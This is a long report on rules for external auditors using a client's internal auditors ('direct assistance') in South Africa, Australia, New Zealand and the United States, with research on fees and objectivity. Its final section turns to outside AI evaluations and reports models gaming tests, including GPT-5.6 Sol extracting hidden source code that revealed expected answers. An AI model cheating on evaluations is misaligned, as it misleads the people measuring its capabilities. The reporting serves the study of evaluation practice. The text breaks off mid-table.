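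The regulator also advised auditors to consider the consequences for clients that operate in countries that ban direct assistance, since the British ban, for example, also covers component auditors overseas.

### The separate rule on audit firms

The IRBA reminded firms of another rule in its code of conduct, which forbids a firm from providing internal audit services to a client it audits externally. The IAASB uses this combination as an example of the self-review threat.

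The South African rule matters more where direct assistance is legal, because it also stops a firm from supplying a client with internal auditors and then using them on the external audit. The German institute IDW had pointed out this loophole to IESBA in 2012.

A different accounting firm may still run the manufacturer's internal audit department and lend its people to the external auditor. These people would not be the manufacturer's employees, but their firm would depend on the manufacturer for the contract. The external auditor would have to consider that dependence when assessing threats to their objectivity.

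### What could justify the South African decision

The IRBA did not publish the results of its consultation, name the people it had consulted or explain why it had wanted a ban. Its committee had asked about the use of direct assistance, so the board presumably learned whether the practice was common. A ban would have raised costs and disrupted audits if many auditors relied on direct assistance, and the board may have thought a ban unnecessary if few did. But a regulator could also ban a rare practice with little expense or disruption, so figures on use would not be enough to decide on a ban without some view of how harmful direct assistance is.

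The board also took into account a change to its code, published in March 2014, which adopted IESBA's new definition of the engagement team. The change made the code consistent with allowing direct assistance but did not require the board to allow it. The FRC had adopted the same definition and still banned direct assistance.

A reasonable case for the reversal is that the international conditions keep internal auditors away from important judgments, and that inspections give external auditors a reason to follow those conditions. The IRBA's reminders fit this argument, although the IRBA did not make it explicitly. It also did not address the European regulators' view that a client's employees should not test its accounts at all, or say whether it had consulted investors.

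The legal basis of a ban also affects how easily a regulator can withdraw it. South Africa's board had made the decision itself, so it could reverse it after learning more. Spain's regulator would have had to abandon its interpretation of the audit act, however common or harmless the practice turned out to be. The regulators in Luxembourg and Ireland could delete a paragraph from their standards, but they would then have to explain how an employee of the audited company satisfies Article 22.

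| Country | Position | Where the rule is |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Banned in statutory audits | Regulator's supplement to ISA 610 |
| Ireland | Banned in all audits under Irish standards | Paragraph added to the national edition of ISA 610 |
| Spain | Banned | Independence rules in the audit act, with notes in the standard |
| Netherlands | Banned in statutory audits | Professional body's rules for audit firms, approved by a minister |
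| South Africa | Allowed in 2014 after a short-lived ban | Decision of the regulator's board to apply the international text |
| New Zealand | Allowed | National edition of ISA 610 |

New Zealand adopted the international text with direct assistance allowed. Its standard-setting board approved XRB's *ISA (NZ) 610 (Revised 2013) Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) in February 2013, the same month the FRC announced its plan for a ban. The standard has the legal status of a regulation, so the board could have used it to forbid direct assistance, as its counterparts in Britain and Ireland did. By June 2022 the board had amended the standard several times, mostly to match changes in other standards, but still allowed direct assistance.

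## Australia: a ban with the force of law and its effect on group audits

Australia and New Zealand try to keep their auditing standards in line with each other, but in 2013 they differed on direct assistance. New Zealand kept the international rules. On 11 November the AUASB banned direct assistance for reporting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2014, in a new edition of ASA 610, the Australian version of ISA 610.

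### Why the standard binds auditors

The AUASB made ASA 610 under section 336 of the Corporations Act 2001, Australia's main company law, so the standard is a legislative instrument. Section 307A(1) of the Act requires auditors to follow such standards. An external auditor who has the manufacturer's internal auditor look up sixty invoices for her therefore breaches the Act, even if he makes no mistakes.

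The ban covers audits and the more limited checks called reviews. In a group audit, it extends to work on overseas subsidiaries. The AUASB deleted the text setting out the IAASB's conditions for direct assistance. AUASB's *Prohibiting Sustainability Assurance Practitioners from using Direct Assistance by Internal Auditors* (2024), a later consultation paper, explains that the ban also applies to internal auditors from an outside firm. If another accounting firm runs the manufacturer's internal audit department, the external auditor cannot use that firm's staff for direct assistance either.

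### The board's reasons

The AUASB explained its reasons for the ban in *Basis for Conclusions ASA 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). Its main reason, like the British regulator's earlier that year, was that internal auditors are not independent of the company, and people who rely on audits expect auditors to be. The board also wanted to divide responsibility more clearly between internal and external auditors.

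Australian law requires external auditors to be independent and sceptical, to exercise professional judgment, and to have suitable skills and experience. These duties do not bind an internal auditor who helps with the external audit. The board gave this as a further reason for a ban, though it wrote only that "it could be argued" that a ban would contribute to audit quality in this way. The external auditor would still be legally responsible for her opinion, so she would have a reason to check the internal auditor's work.

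The AUASB also believed that direct assistance was uncommon in Australia, although it had only anecdotal evidence. It cited a Treasury review from 2010 as evidence that people thought well of Australian audits, and saw no reason to start permitting the practice. The review may show that Australian audits did well without much direct assistance, but it doesn't show that direct assistance would have made them worse.

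The AUASB presented the ban as confirming an existing rule. It read the 2009 standard as prohibiting direct assistance, although the standard did not deal with the subject and the IAASB had conceded that the same wording left the IAASB's intention unclear. The AUASB's better argument was that the Australian ethics code also ruled out direct assistance.

### The objections and the board's replies

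The AUASB held discussions in March 2013 and published a draft in August. Some respondents objected that a ban would depart from ISA 610 and from the board's policy of following international standards and harmonising with New Zealand. The board replied that ISA 610 allows for national bans. This reply is slightly circular, because the AUASB's own standard contains the ban, but the British regulator had taken the same view of its own standard.

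The board's policy also let it change an international text in the public interest if the text did not fit principles and practices considered appropriate in Australia, so the decision depended on the board's judgment. The AUASB later noted that New Zealand's board had found no compelling reason to amend the same text.

On audit quality, one respondent thought the international safeguards were sufficient and another doubted that a ban would promote quality. The AUASB answered that a ban would improve quality because it reinforces independence and the actual and perceived integrity of the audit. It did not compare audits with and without direct assistance.

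Two respondents feared higher costs, particularly in groups whose foreign auditors already used direct assistance. The board accepted that there might be practical and commercial problems, but expected them in relatively few audits. It promised to issue a guidance statement as soon as possible.

### An Australian parent with a foreign subsidiary

Suppose the manufacturer has its head office in Melbourne and owns a subsidiary in Auckland, where direct assistance is legal. A New Zealand firm audits the subsidiary and reports to the Australian group auditor, who signs the opinion on the whole group. The firm tests 200 of the subsidiary's invoices. The firm's staff check 140, and the subsidiary's internal auditors check the other 60 on the firm's instructions. The firm then rechecks six of the 60. If it has met the other conditions in the New Zealand standard, its use of the internal auditors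 is allowed in New Zealand.

The Australian group auditor could have avoided the problem at the planning stage. In its May 2015 bulletin, the AUASB called it essential to tell foreign auditors about the ban early, so that they can plan the work without internal auditors. The New Zealand firm would then have sent its own staff to check all 200 invoices, and probably charged more.

If she learns of the direct assistance only after the work is finished, she first has to find out whether it matters to the group's accounts. The bulletin covers cases where both the foreign company and the matter the internal auditors tested are material, meaning large or important enough to affect readers' decisions. If the Auckland customers owe $50,000 and the whole group's customers owe $80 million, she probably doesn't need to do any more work on the invoices.

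If the Auckland invoices are material, she should ask the New Zealand firm which tests the internal auditors did and which of their results the firm rechecked. The bulletin has no worked figures, so the results below come from applying the ban to this example.

| What happened in Auckland | What the Australian group auditor can do |
|---|---|
| The firm's staff checked 140 invoices | Use the results, after her usual review of a component auditor's work |
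| The firm's staff rechecked six of the internal auditors' 60 invoices | Use the firm's own results for those six |
| Only the internal auditors checked the other 54 | Set these results aside and obtain other evidence |
| Internal auditors tested more invoices for their own programme, and the firm repeated some of those tests | Use the work if it meets the remaining conditions of ASA 610 |

The simplest remedy is for the New Zealand firm to check the 54 invoices itself. At ten minutes each, this takes nine hours, plus the time to reopen a finished file. The group auditor could instead do the work herself or find another test that gives her enough evidence about the same debts. According to the AUASB, she may tell the manufacturer's board about the extra work.

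If the internal auditors also watched a stock count in Auckland on 31 December on the firm's behalf, that work is harder to replace, because nobody can watch the same count again in February. The firm could count the stock then and work backwards through the deliveries and sales since the year-end, but the result would depend on the accuracy of those records. If the group auditor still lacked enough evidence about a material amount, she might have to modify her opinion, telling readers that she could not give it without reservation.

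The wording of the ban leaves some doubt about whether it applies to the New Zealand firm itself. The Australian standard covers work on an overseas component "conducted in accordance with the Australian Auditing Standards", and the firm may have followed only New Zealand's standards. The British ban has no such limit. In practice, the Australian group auditor carries the risk, because she needs enough evidence under Australian standards before she signs.

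### An Australian subsidiary that depends on work done abroad

A different problem arises when the parent is foreign. Suppose the manufacturer is now the Australian subsidiary of a Canadian group, and a shared service centre in Toronto processes invoices for every company in the group. The group's Canadian auditor tests the centre with help from the group's internal auditors, as Canadian rules allow under certain conditions. The Australian auditor relies on those tests for her own opinion on the subsidiary without being told who did them.

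A respondent to the AUASB warned in 2013 that an auditor in this position might unknowingly breach section 307A(1). The same could happen if an outside company ran the service centre and that company's auditor used direct assistance. The board replied that it expected firms to have procedures for identifying such cases "to the extent possible" and to avoid relying on the evidence. It did not say whether an auditor who asked reasonable questions but received a wrong answer would still breach the Act.

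The Australian auditor has less control here than in the Auckland example, where she was the group auditor and could instruct the New Zealand firm. Here the Canadian firm leads the group audit and doesn't need to change its methods for one subsidiary. The AUASB advised auditors in her position to tell the group auditor about the ban early and find out how much internal auditors had helped. She can then decide whether she needs more evidence. For instance, she could choose sixty invoices processed in Toronto for the Australian company and compare them with delivery notes kept in Australia.

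If an outside company runs the centre, she may have only a report by its auditor on whether the centre's controls work. The company may have many other customers and little reason to answer questions from the auditor of one of them. The AUASB therefore advised her to warn the manufacturer, when they agree the terms of the audit, that she may need to contact the outside company's auditor and may want the manufacturer to help arrange this.

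She then has to judge the report. The bulletin told her to consider the other auditor's competence and independence, the standards he followed, and how important the centre's work is to the manufacturer's accounts. She should also look at the manufacturer's own controls, such as a monthly comparison of Toronto's figures with local sales. If internal auditors may have helped, she has to consider how that affects the report's reliability.

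After this assessment, she may rely on the report fully, partly or not at all. If she cannot get enough evidence elsewhere, she must qualify her opinion or, when the possible errors are material and pervasive, decline to give one.

In its 2013 reply, the board had expected firms to avoid evidence obtained through direct assistance. The bulletin was more flexible, and an auditor could decide that a foreign report was good enough even if internal auditors might have done some of the testing. She still could not accept the same help from the manufacturer's own internal auditors in Australia. Treating the two cases differently makes practical sense, because she cannot rerun the audit of a company that is not her client, but it weakens the claim that independence requires a strict rule.

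By the time the advice came, companies with a calendar year had finished their first year under the ban and those with a June year-end had only weeks left, so it was too late to give foreign auditors early instructions for those years. The bulletin also did not settle the legal question about section 307A(1). AUASB bulletins are not authoritative, so an auditor who followed this one could not be sure of complying with the Act.

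### The 2024 request to reconsider the ban

In September 2024 the AUASB proposed extending the ban to assurance of sustainability reports, because the new international standard, ISSA 5000, permits direct assistance where national rules do not forbid it. The AUASB also asked whether it should reconsider the ban in financial audits.

Two large professional bodies, CPA Australia and Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand, set out their views in *Consultation Paper on Prohibiting Sustainability Assurance Practitioners from using Direct Assistance* (2024), a letter dated 28 November. They accepted extending the ban to sustainability assurance for the time being, since different rules for the two kinds of report could confuse readers. But they wanted the board to revisit ASA 610 "sooner rather than later" and allow direct assistance under the international safeguards.

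They argued that auditing and corporate governance had changed a lot since 2013, and that the ban still caused problems for groups with service centres in countries such as the United States, Canada and New Zealand. Australia was also short of auditors, and sustainability work would make the shortage worse. Internal auditors could help ease the shortage, but working on the external audit leaves them less time for their own department's programme, unless the company hires more of them.

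The two bodies also suggested treating internal auditors as experts, whom an external auditor assesses for objectivity rather than independence. The comparison suits an internal auditor who knows how to measure a factory's emissions, but not one who looks up invoices, which a trainee from the audit firm could do.

According to the letter, most respondents in 2013 thought the international safeguards would be sufficient. The AUASB's summary from that year does not include such a count. The consultation paper also asked how much the sustainability ban would cost as a percentage of audit fees, and the two bodies answered "No comment". They may have had no figures, but an estimate would have helped their case.

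### How others responded

Most of those who answered the board disagreed with the two bodies about ASA 610. AUASB's *ISSA 5000* (2024), a set of staff papers for the board's December meeting, tallies the ten written submissions. Eight supported a ban in sustainability assurance. Only six addressed the ban in financial audits, and four of those opposed reconsidering it. More than 90 people attended four roundtables, where a majority took the same view.

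The council of public-sector auditors-general, ACAG, supported the sustainability ban because internal auditors are less independent of management and might be biased. The Institute of Public Accountants (IPA, 2024) thought the existing ban was correct. Its letter is not in the staff's list of submissions, and including it would make the count five to two against reconsidering ASA 610.

The Australian branch of the Institute of Internal Auditors opposed both bans and called it a "misconception" that internal auditors can threaten external auditors' independence. According to the AUASB staff's summary, the branch and GHD, an assurance provider that is not an accounting firm, argued that internal auditors have their own professional standards and report directly to the board or audit committee. An independent expert must also assess their department at least every five years. These safeguards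 concern internal auditors' competence and objectivity but do not address independence.

The opponents also argued that a ban might conflict with the Corporations Act. Section 312 requires a company's officers to assist the auditor, and the opponents read section 310 as allowing her to obtain assistance. The staff pointed out that the internal auditors who do the work may not be officers, a term that covers directors and others who make major decisions. But an officer might agree to lend them to the auditor, so the staff wanted to examine the point further. The conflict seems avoidable, because an officer can assist the auditor by giving her the invoices and answering her questions, without lending her someone to check the invoices.

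The staff answered several other objections. For example, they noted that auditors already dealt with different national rules in financial audits. But they left the reply space blank for the argument that a ban would reduce the number of people available for sustainability work.

### The decision on sustainability reports

The staff offered the board three options: delay a decision on direct assistance, ban it outright, or ban it temporarily and consider a later review that would include ASA 610. On 28 January 2025 the board heard from representatives of the Institute of Internal Auditors and then chose a ban. AUASB's *Minutes of the 156th Meeting of the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board* (2025) contain no decision to review ASA 610. The board agreed to have its staff work with the institute on guidance about permitted uses of internal audit's work.

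AUASB's *Basis for Conclusions ASSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) gives two reasons for banning direct assistance: consistency with ASA 610 and the Australian ethics code, and the support of most respondents. The ethics code already banned direct assistance in sustainability assurance, and the AUASB did not expect the code's issuer to change its position. These are good reasons for having one rule, but they do not address the argument that the rule for financial audits is wrong.

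The new standard, ASSA 5000, applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2025, nearly two years before the international standard takes effect. It enforces the ban by changing the definition of the engagement team, which IESBA had changed in 2013 to allow direct assistance (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). Practitioners may still use tests that internal auditors did for their own programme.

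The ban is harder to avoid in Australia than in Britain, where these checks are voluntary. The Corporations Act requires the largest Australian companies to publish climate reports for years beginning on or after 1 January 2025, and their financial auditors must check those reports. Smaller companies follow later. A practitioner can avoid the ban by not claiming to follow ASSA 5000, but only in voluntary work.

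### The position in 2026

An AUASB instrument from October 2025 still lists ASA 610 among the current auditing standards. Under Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Financial Reporting System Reform) Act 2026* (2026), a new body, External Reporting Australia, replaced the AUASB and took over making auditing standards on 1 December 2026. This change does not itself legalise direct assistance, which appears to remain banned under Australian standards in both financial audits and sustainability assurance.

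Like the AUASB before it, External Reporting Australia may modify international standards to suit Australia's legal and institutional environment, so it can keep the ban. It must analyse the costs and benefits of a proposed standard as far as reasonably practicable. A proposal to lift the ban would therefore need the kind of cost estimate that the two professional bodies did not supply in 2024. To lift the ban, External Reporting Australia would have to amend both ASA 610 and ASSA 5000, and the separate board responsible for the ethics code would have to change its rules as well.

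## The United States: permission, and what studies of it found

Direct assistance is legal in the United States, which is one reason American service centres cause trouble for Australian auditors. American standards covered it long before the international standard did. The PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Internal Audit Function* reproduces guidance on direct assistance for audits of periods ending after 15 December 1991.

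Two bodies now write the American rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of listed companies and of brokers. The Auditing Standards Board of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, covers most other audits, such as those of private companies.

### Listed companies

The PCAOB covers direct assistance in one paragraph of AS 2605, its standard on internal audit. The current wording is in its *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, a booklet for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. An external auditor may ask internal auditors for direct assistance unless another PCAOB standard requires her to do the work herself. She must assess their competence and objectivity and explain to them what the tests are for. She must also supervise, review, evaluate and test their work "to the extent appropriate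 in the circumstances".

If the manufacturer is listed in New York, its external auditor can therefore ask an internal auditor to look up sixty invoices without first getting a written promise from him or the company. AS 2605 also has no specific rule against him retesting invoice approval, even if he reported on it in the spring. The external auditor would have to decide whether his earlier report makes him too partial for the task.

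The PCAOB reserves some work for the external auditor. She must always make the judgments about risk, significant estimates and whether there has been enough testing. She must also choose which customers to ask to confirm their debts, send the requests and receive the replies herself. For amounts that are large and either risky or hard to judge, internal auditors' work cannot replace all of her own tests. But she may decide not to directly test smaller, low-risk items, such as prepaid expenses.

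The same booklet requires the auditor to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". The PCAOB acknowledges in a footnote that internal auditors are not independent of the company.

The PCAOB judges an auditor's independence by what a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude. That investor would know that the external auditor chose the invoices and checked some of the results. The British regulator based its argument for a ban on what shareholders expect, and most shareholders know much less about how an audit works.

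### Tests of internal control

Many American listed companies also need an external auditor's opinion on their internal controls. The PCAOB's standard for this work, AS 2201, goes further than the international standard by allowing the external auditor to receive direct assistance from internal auditors, other company employees, and outsiders who work for management or the audit committee.

If the manufacturer requires a second person to approve each invoice, a member of its compliance staff could check on the external auditor's behalf that sixty invoices have the second signature. ISA 610 would not allow this, because the employee does not belong to the internal audit function.

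The external auditor must still assess the helper. She can rely on an internal auditor only if he is competent and objective, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Under AS 2201, the same two tests apply to other helpers, and competence cannot make up for low objectivity. The sales-ledger manager would therefore fail the objectivity test because he runs the process. The external auditor must also do more of the work herself when a control carries a higher risk.

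AS 2201 specifically mentions direct assistance in work that helps the auditor understand how errors could arise, such as following one sale through the company's records from order to payment. Because this work takes judgment, the auditor must do it herself or supervise the people who assist her.

If the results show that the approval control works well, the external auditor may test fewer invoices in the audit of the accounts. Work by employees outside internal audit can thus reduce testing in that audit, even though AS 2605 mentions only internal auditors as a source of direct assistance for it.

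### Private companies and other audits

The AICPA's *SAS No. 128, Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2014), which auditors know as AU-C 610, took effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2014, the same date as the international rules on direct assistance. The AICPA's board based the standard on ISA 610, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

The board left out all four international prohibitions. In an exhibit to SAS 128, its staff explained that the two bans on work involving judgment partly repeated another requirement that the external auditor consider how much judgment the work involves when assigning it. The board thought the other two bans, on retesting reported work and on helping to evaluate internal audit, were unnecessary because a proper assessment of objectivity would rule out the same tasks.

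That may be true in clear cases, but the two approaches can give different answers. Under ISA 610, the internal auditor who reported on invoice approvals in the spring may not retest them in January. Under the American standard, the external auditor considers how serious the threat to the internal auditor's objectivity is and whether any safeguard reduces it. If he is the only person available, she may be tempted to conclude that he is objective enough. A reviewer could disagree with her judgment but could not point to a specific ban she had broken.

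Some of the missing restrictions appear elsewhere in the standard. The external auditor must make all the significant judgments, and where the risk is significant, the guidance limits internal auditors to work that requires little judgment. It also advises against asking them to question staff about fraud risks or choose the unpredictable procedures.

The board kept the requirement that the company promise in writing not to interfere, but dropped the requirement that the internal auditors themselves agree. Its reason was the "established practice and historical experience" of direct assistance in the United States. The exhibit cites no study of that experience. The external auditor may still ask internal auditors for a written acknowledgment if she thinks it necessary.

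The external auditor also has to tell the client's board how she plans to use direct assistance, but the board does not have to agree that the amount is reasonable. The AICPA's board thought that this notice gave the client's board enough opportunity to object.

The American text is stricter than the IAASB's in one respect, because it requires the external auditor to instruct internal auditors to bring her any accounting or auditing problems they find. The IAASB only suggests this. The AICPA's board handled the dispute over the audit team the same way IESBA did. According to O'Reilly's *AU-C 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, it changed a quality-control standard so that the team excludes members of the internal audit function.

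| Question | ISA 610 | AS 2605 and AS 2201, listed companies | AU-C 610, most other audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company promise in writing not to interfere? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must internal auditors sign an agreement? | Yes | No | No, but the auditor may ask for one |
| May internal auditors retest work they have reported on? | No | No specific ban | No specific ban, but the board's staff expected the objectivity assessment to rule it out |
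| Must the external auditor test some of their results? | Yes | Yes, as far as appropriate | Yes |
| May staff outside internal audit help? | No | Yes, in tests of internal control | No |

### Whether it makes audits cheaper

Researchers have studied whether help from internal auditors lowers the audit fee at American companies. Most of these studies treat all such help alike, but Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2011), in *Reconciling Archival and Experimental Research*, separated direct assistance from the use of work internal audit had already done.

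Prawitt and colleagues examined companies' "unexpected" audit fees, the difference between the actual fee and the fee a statistical model predicts for a similar company. If the model predicts $1 million for the manufacturer and it pays $940,000, its unexpected fee is minus $60,000. They found lower unexpected fees where internal audit contributed to the external audit. Their results suggested that the reduction came with direct assistance and not with reliance on work internal audit had already done.

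This makes sense if direct assistance replaces hours that the audit firm would otherwise charge for. Using earlier work may save little, because the external auditor has to evaluate it first. *The Effect of an Internal Audit Function on Audit Effort*, which draws on the working papers of one of the four largest audit firms, offers some support for this explanation. Where auditors relied heavily on internal audit, they moved work from the year-end to earlier in the year but did not significantly reduce its extent.

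Survey results from Portugal and Spain, which were both on the AUASB's list of countries with bans, are more mixed. Silva, Inácio and Vieira questioned 131 external auditors in Portugal and 149 in Spain. The Spanish auditors reported that using internal audit reduced their planned hours and tests, but not the fee. The Portuguese auditors did not think it had enough influence to change the number of detailed tests or the fee. If the Spanish answers are accurate, clients do not always pay less when auditors save time.

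The American fee result also does not show that direct assistance caused the reduction. Finance directors who bargain hard might lend the auditor staff and also get a lower fee, which they might have got without lending anyone. The data came from the Institute of Internal Auditors, which restricts access to them, so other researchers cannot freely check the analysis.

European regulators had feared that clients would use the fee to press for more direct assistance. Gramling (1999) studied how audit managers plan their reliance on internal audit when a client wants a lower fee. The managers reduced their planned hours even though the quality of the internal auditors' work was questionable. They also made reductions when the client had expressed no preference about fees, and their own partners' stated preferences did not offset the pressure from clients. The study covered reliance in general,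 but a manager who can replace her own staff with the client's faces the same temptation.

The other main fee study, *Audit Fee Reductions from Internal Audit-Provided Assistance* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2012), related the reductions to the audit committee's oversight of internal audit and to the department's resources. With more of either, external auditors appeared to give internal auditors higher-value tasks, not just more tasks. Assistance from outsourced internal auditors also had economic advantages, but these were smaller when a company's own department had more oversight or money.

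It is reassuring if external auditors entrust more work to internal audit departments with better oversight. But a task that saves more money does not necessarily suit a client's employee, because it may also require more judgment, which is a reason for caution under ISA 610. The main result covers internal audit assistance in general, so it does not show how much of the saving came from direct assistance.

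Audit fees also leave out the cost of the internal auditors' own time, so the company saves less than the fee suggests.

### Whether it makes audits faster, and who provides it

Studies of audit speed measure audit delay, the number of days needed to complete the audit. In *Internal Audit Assistance and External Audit Timeliness* (2012), Abbott, Parker and Peters found that companies whose internal auditors gave more assistance had shorter delays. The strength of the relationship depended on factors such as how well the internal and external auditors coordinated and how much the company invested in internal audit. Again, the main result does not separate direct assistance from other help.

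Pizzini, Lin and Ziegenfuss (2014), in *The Impact of Internal Audit Function Quality and Contribution on Audit Delay*, separated direct assistance from work that internal auditors did independently. They used 292 observations, each covering one company in one year, from before section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced the reports on internal control. Audits finished four days sooner when internal auditors contributed relevant independent work. The researchers reported no similar gain from direct assistance.

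In the two studies that distinguish the practices, direct assistance is associated with lower fees and internal audit's own work with faster audits. These results are compatible. Internal auditors can finish tests for their own programme in October, which leaves the external auditor less to do after the year-end. Direct assistance in January may replace some of the external auditor's staff without shortening the busiest weeks of the audit.

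Pizzini and colleagues also found that high-quality internal audit departments contributed independent work, while low-quality departments gave direct assistance. This pattern could make direct assistance look worse than it is, because any poor results in audits that used it might be due to weak internal audit departments.

External auditors may have had a sensible reason for this pattern. A weak department may not plan its own tests well enough for the external auditor to use them, but one of its employees might still be able to compare sixty invoices with a list. In direct assistance, the external auditor supplies the plan and can watch the work. The finding is still a problem for anyone who defends direct assistance by pointing to well-run departments at large companies, because those departments may have been the least likely to provide it. The data are also old, and both internal audit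 and the rules have changed since.

| Study | What it measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prawitt and colleagues | Unexpected audit fees | Lower with direct assistance, but not with reliance on earlier work | Hard bargaining could explain both the assistance and the lower fee |
| Abbott and colleagues, fee study | Fee reductions from internal audit assistance | Higher-value tasks where internal audit had more oversight or resources | Main result does not isolate direct assistance |
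| Abbott and colleagues, timing study | Days to complete the audit | Shorter delay with more assistance | Main result does not isolate direct assistance |
| Pizzini and colleagues | Days to complete the audit, in 292 company-years | Four days shorter with independent work by internal audit | Departments that gave direct assistance were of lower quality |

### Whether internal auditors favour their employer

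Several experiments bear on the main worry about direct assistance, that employees will be too lenient with their own company. Stefaniak, Houston and Cornell (2012) asked internal and external auditors to evaluate weaknesses in internal controls. As expected, the internal auditors identified more strongly with the company. But there was some evidence that they were less lenient than the external auditors, and those who identified most with their employer were the least lenient. Among external auditors, those who identified more with the client were more lenient.

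This is the best evidence here against the assumption that a loyal employee hides problems. An internal auditor who cares about his company may want it to fix a bad control. But he risks nothing in an experiment, while at work the finance director may have a say in his next job. Reporting a weak control is also part of his ordinary role, but he may be less willing to point out a wrong invoice, which could reduce the company's published profit or contradict his own earlier report.

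Burt (2016) found that other employees were more willing to tell an internal auditor than an external one about control weaknesses, especially serious ones. The clerk who knows that a customer disputes a debt might therefore tell the internal auditor but not the external one. This helps the audit only if the internal auditor passes the information on.

An internal auditor's career prospects may influence what he does with such information. Messier, Reynolds, Simon and colleagues (2011) reported that over half of companies with an internal audit department use it to train future managers. An internal auditor at one of these companies may soon work for the people whose invoices he is checking. External auditors charged higher fees to companies that trained managers this way, and in an experiment they considered those companies' internal auditors less objective, though no less competent. Under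 AS 2605, an external auditor assessing objectivity considers whether the company bars internal auditors from auditing departments they are about to join.

Bonuses raise a similar concern. Chen, Chung, Peters and colleagues (2016) found higher audit fees at companies that tied internal auditors' pay to company performance, particularly if the bonuses were in shares or share options. Their survey covered 183 organisations listed on the New York Stock Exchange, with financial data for 2006. Like the higher fees for training grounds, this result suggests that external auditors notice and respond to threats to objectivity, but it does not show whether the internal auditors' work was biased.

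External auditors may also become too trusting. Pike, Chui, Martin and colleagues (2016) gave 107 experienced auditors a case in which some had helped develop the internal audit department's plan. Those auditors considered the department more objective, relied on it more and repeated less of its work. They still relied on it more after learning of a problem that effective controls should have prevented.

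The experiment was about internal audit's own work, but it raises a doubt about direct assistance, in which the external auditor designs the whole test. If involvement in a plan makes her more confident in the people who carry it out, she may recheck too few of the sixty invoices. That would weaken the safeguard that her control over the test is supposed to provide. Researchers could check for this effect by giving auditors identical results and telling only some of them that they had designed the test.

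### Audit quality and investors' trust

None of these studies measures whether direct assistance makes an audit more or less likely to miss an error in the accounts. A lower fee could mean that internal auditors did the same work more cheaply, or that the external auditor did too little. A faster audit is similarly ambiguous. Bame-Aldred, Brandon, Messier and colleagues (2012) reviewed the research on external auditors' reliance on internal audit and found very little on how any form of reliance, including direct assistance, affects audit quality.

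Differences in the quality of internal audit make the question harder to study. Ege (2014) found that companies with better internal audit departments were less likely to have misconduct by management. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, based on a survey of 189 chief internal auditors at large American companies, uses a model in which good internal audit requires both the ability to find errors and the independence to report them. A company with both may publish better accounts whether or not it lends staff to the external auditor. A fair study would have to compare companies with similar departments.

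It would also need a large sample, because serious errors that come to light are uncommon. Suppose 5 percent of companies later correct their accounts when the external auditor uses only her own staff, and 7 percent do so when she uses direct assistance. A study of 292 audits, split equally between the two methods, could expect about 7 corrections in the first group and 10 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 2,200 audits in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the higher rate at the usual level of statistical significance.

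These percentages are invented, but they show how direct assistance could do moderate harm without anyone noticing. The fee studies have less of this problem, because every audit has a fee. The American evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes Ernst & Young's claim in Britain that direct assistance had not damaged quality.

These studies also do not compare audit quality before and after a national ban. Researchers could not make that comparison with US data, because the United States has permitted direct assistance throughout the period the studies cover. They could make it in Britain or the Netherlands if they knew which audits had used direct assistance before it was banned, and how much.

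The studies also leave open how investors would react, since their subjects are mostly auditors and company employees. American investors can learn something about who worked on an audit, because the PCAOB requires audit firms to report, on a public form, any other accounting firm that contributed at least 5 percent of the audit hours. The requirement doesn't cover the client's internal audit department, which is not an accounting firm. An investor can therefore learn from the form that a Canadian firm did 6 percent of the manufacturer's audit, but not whether the manufacturer's own employees did as much.

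## What developers' staff do in outside evaluations of AI models

AI evaluation reports often disclose more about who did the testing than audit opinions do. METR, a research nonprofit in California, usually lists what a model's developer gave it and says whether the developer could have stopped it from publishing. Its reports, along with those of developers and the British government, show who did most of the work in several evaluations from 2025 and 2026. Developer staff did not carry out tests under an outside evaluator's direction in any of these evaluations, so none involved direct assistance. But they contributed in other ways, some of which affected the result more than checking invoices would affect an audit.

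### From access to publication

An outside evaluator that wants to know whether a new AI model can break into a company's computer network first needs access to the model. After the model is released, the evaluator can often do without the developer's help. In early 2025, for example, METR tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without DeepSeek's involvement.

The developer decides who gets access to a model before release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

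Once it has access, the evaluator sets up the test. It might build a practice network, hide a file in it and count the test as passed if the model retrieves the file. The evaluator then turns to elicitation, which means prompting, tuning or equipping the model so that the test shows what it can do. Much of this work goes into the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of a long task and try again after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how much these choices matter. When UK AISI raised the limit in one of its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. Too few tokens or a weak harness can therefore make a capable model look harmless, and the developer often knows best how to avoid that.

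The evaluator then runs the test and grades the results, which includes checking how the model succeeded. For example, METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need. METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people read the successful attempts and threw out those in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

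Finally, the evaluator judges what the results mean for the risk and publishes its findings. The developer's staff may take part in any of these steps.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for Codex, its own harness, and updated its answers to a questionnaire about its models' risks.

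METR ran its own set of software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it chose to count such attempts.

| How METR treats attempts that involve cheating | Estimated time horizon at 50 percent reliability |
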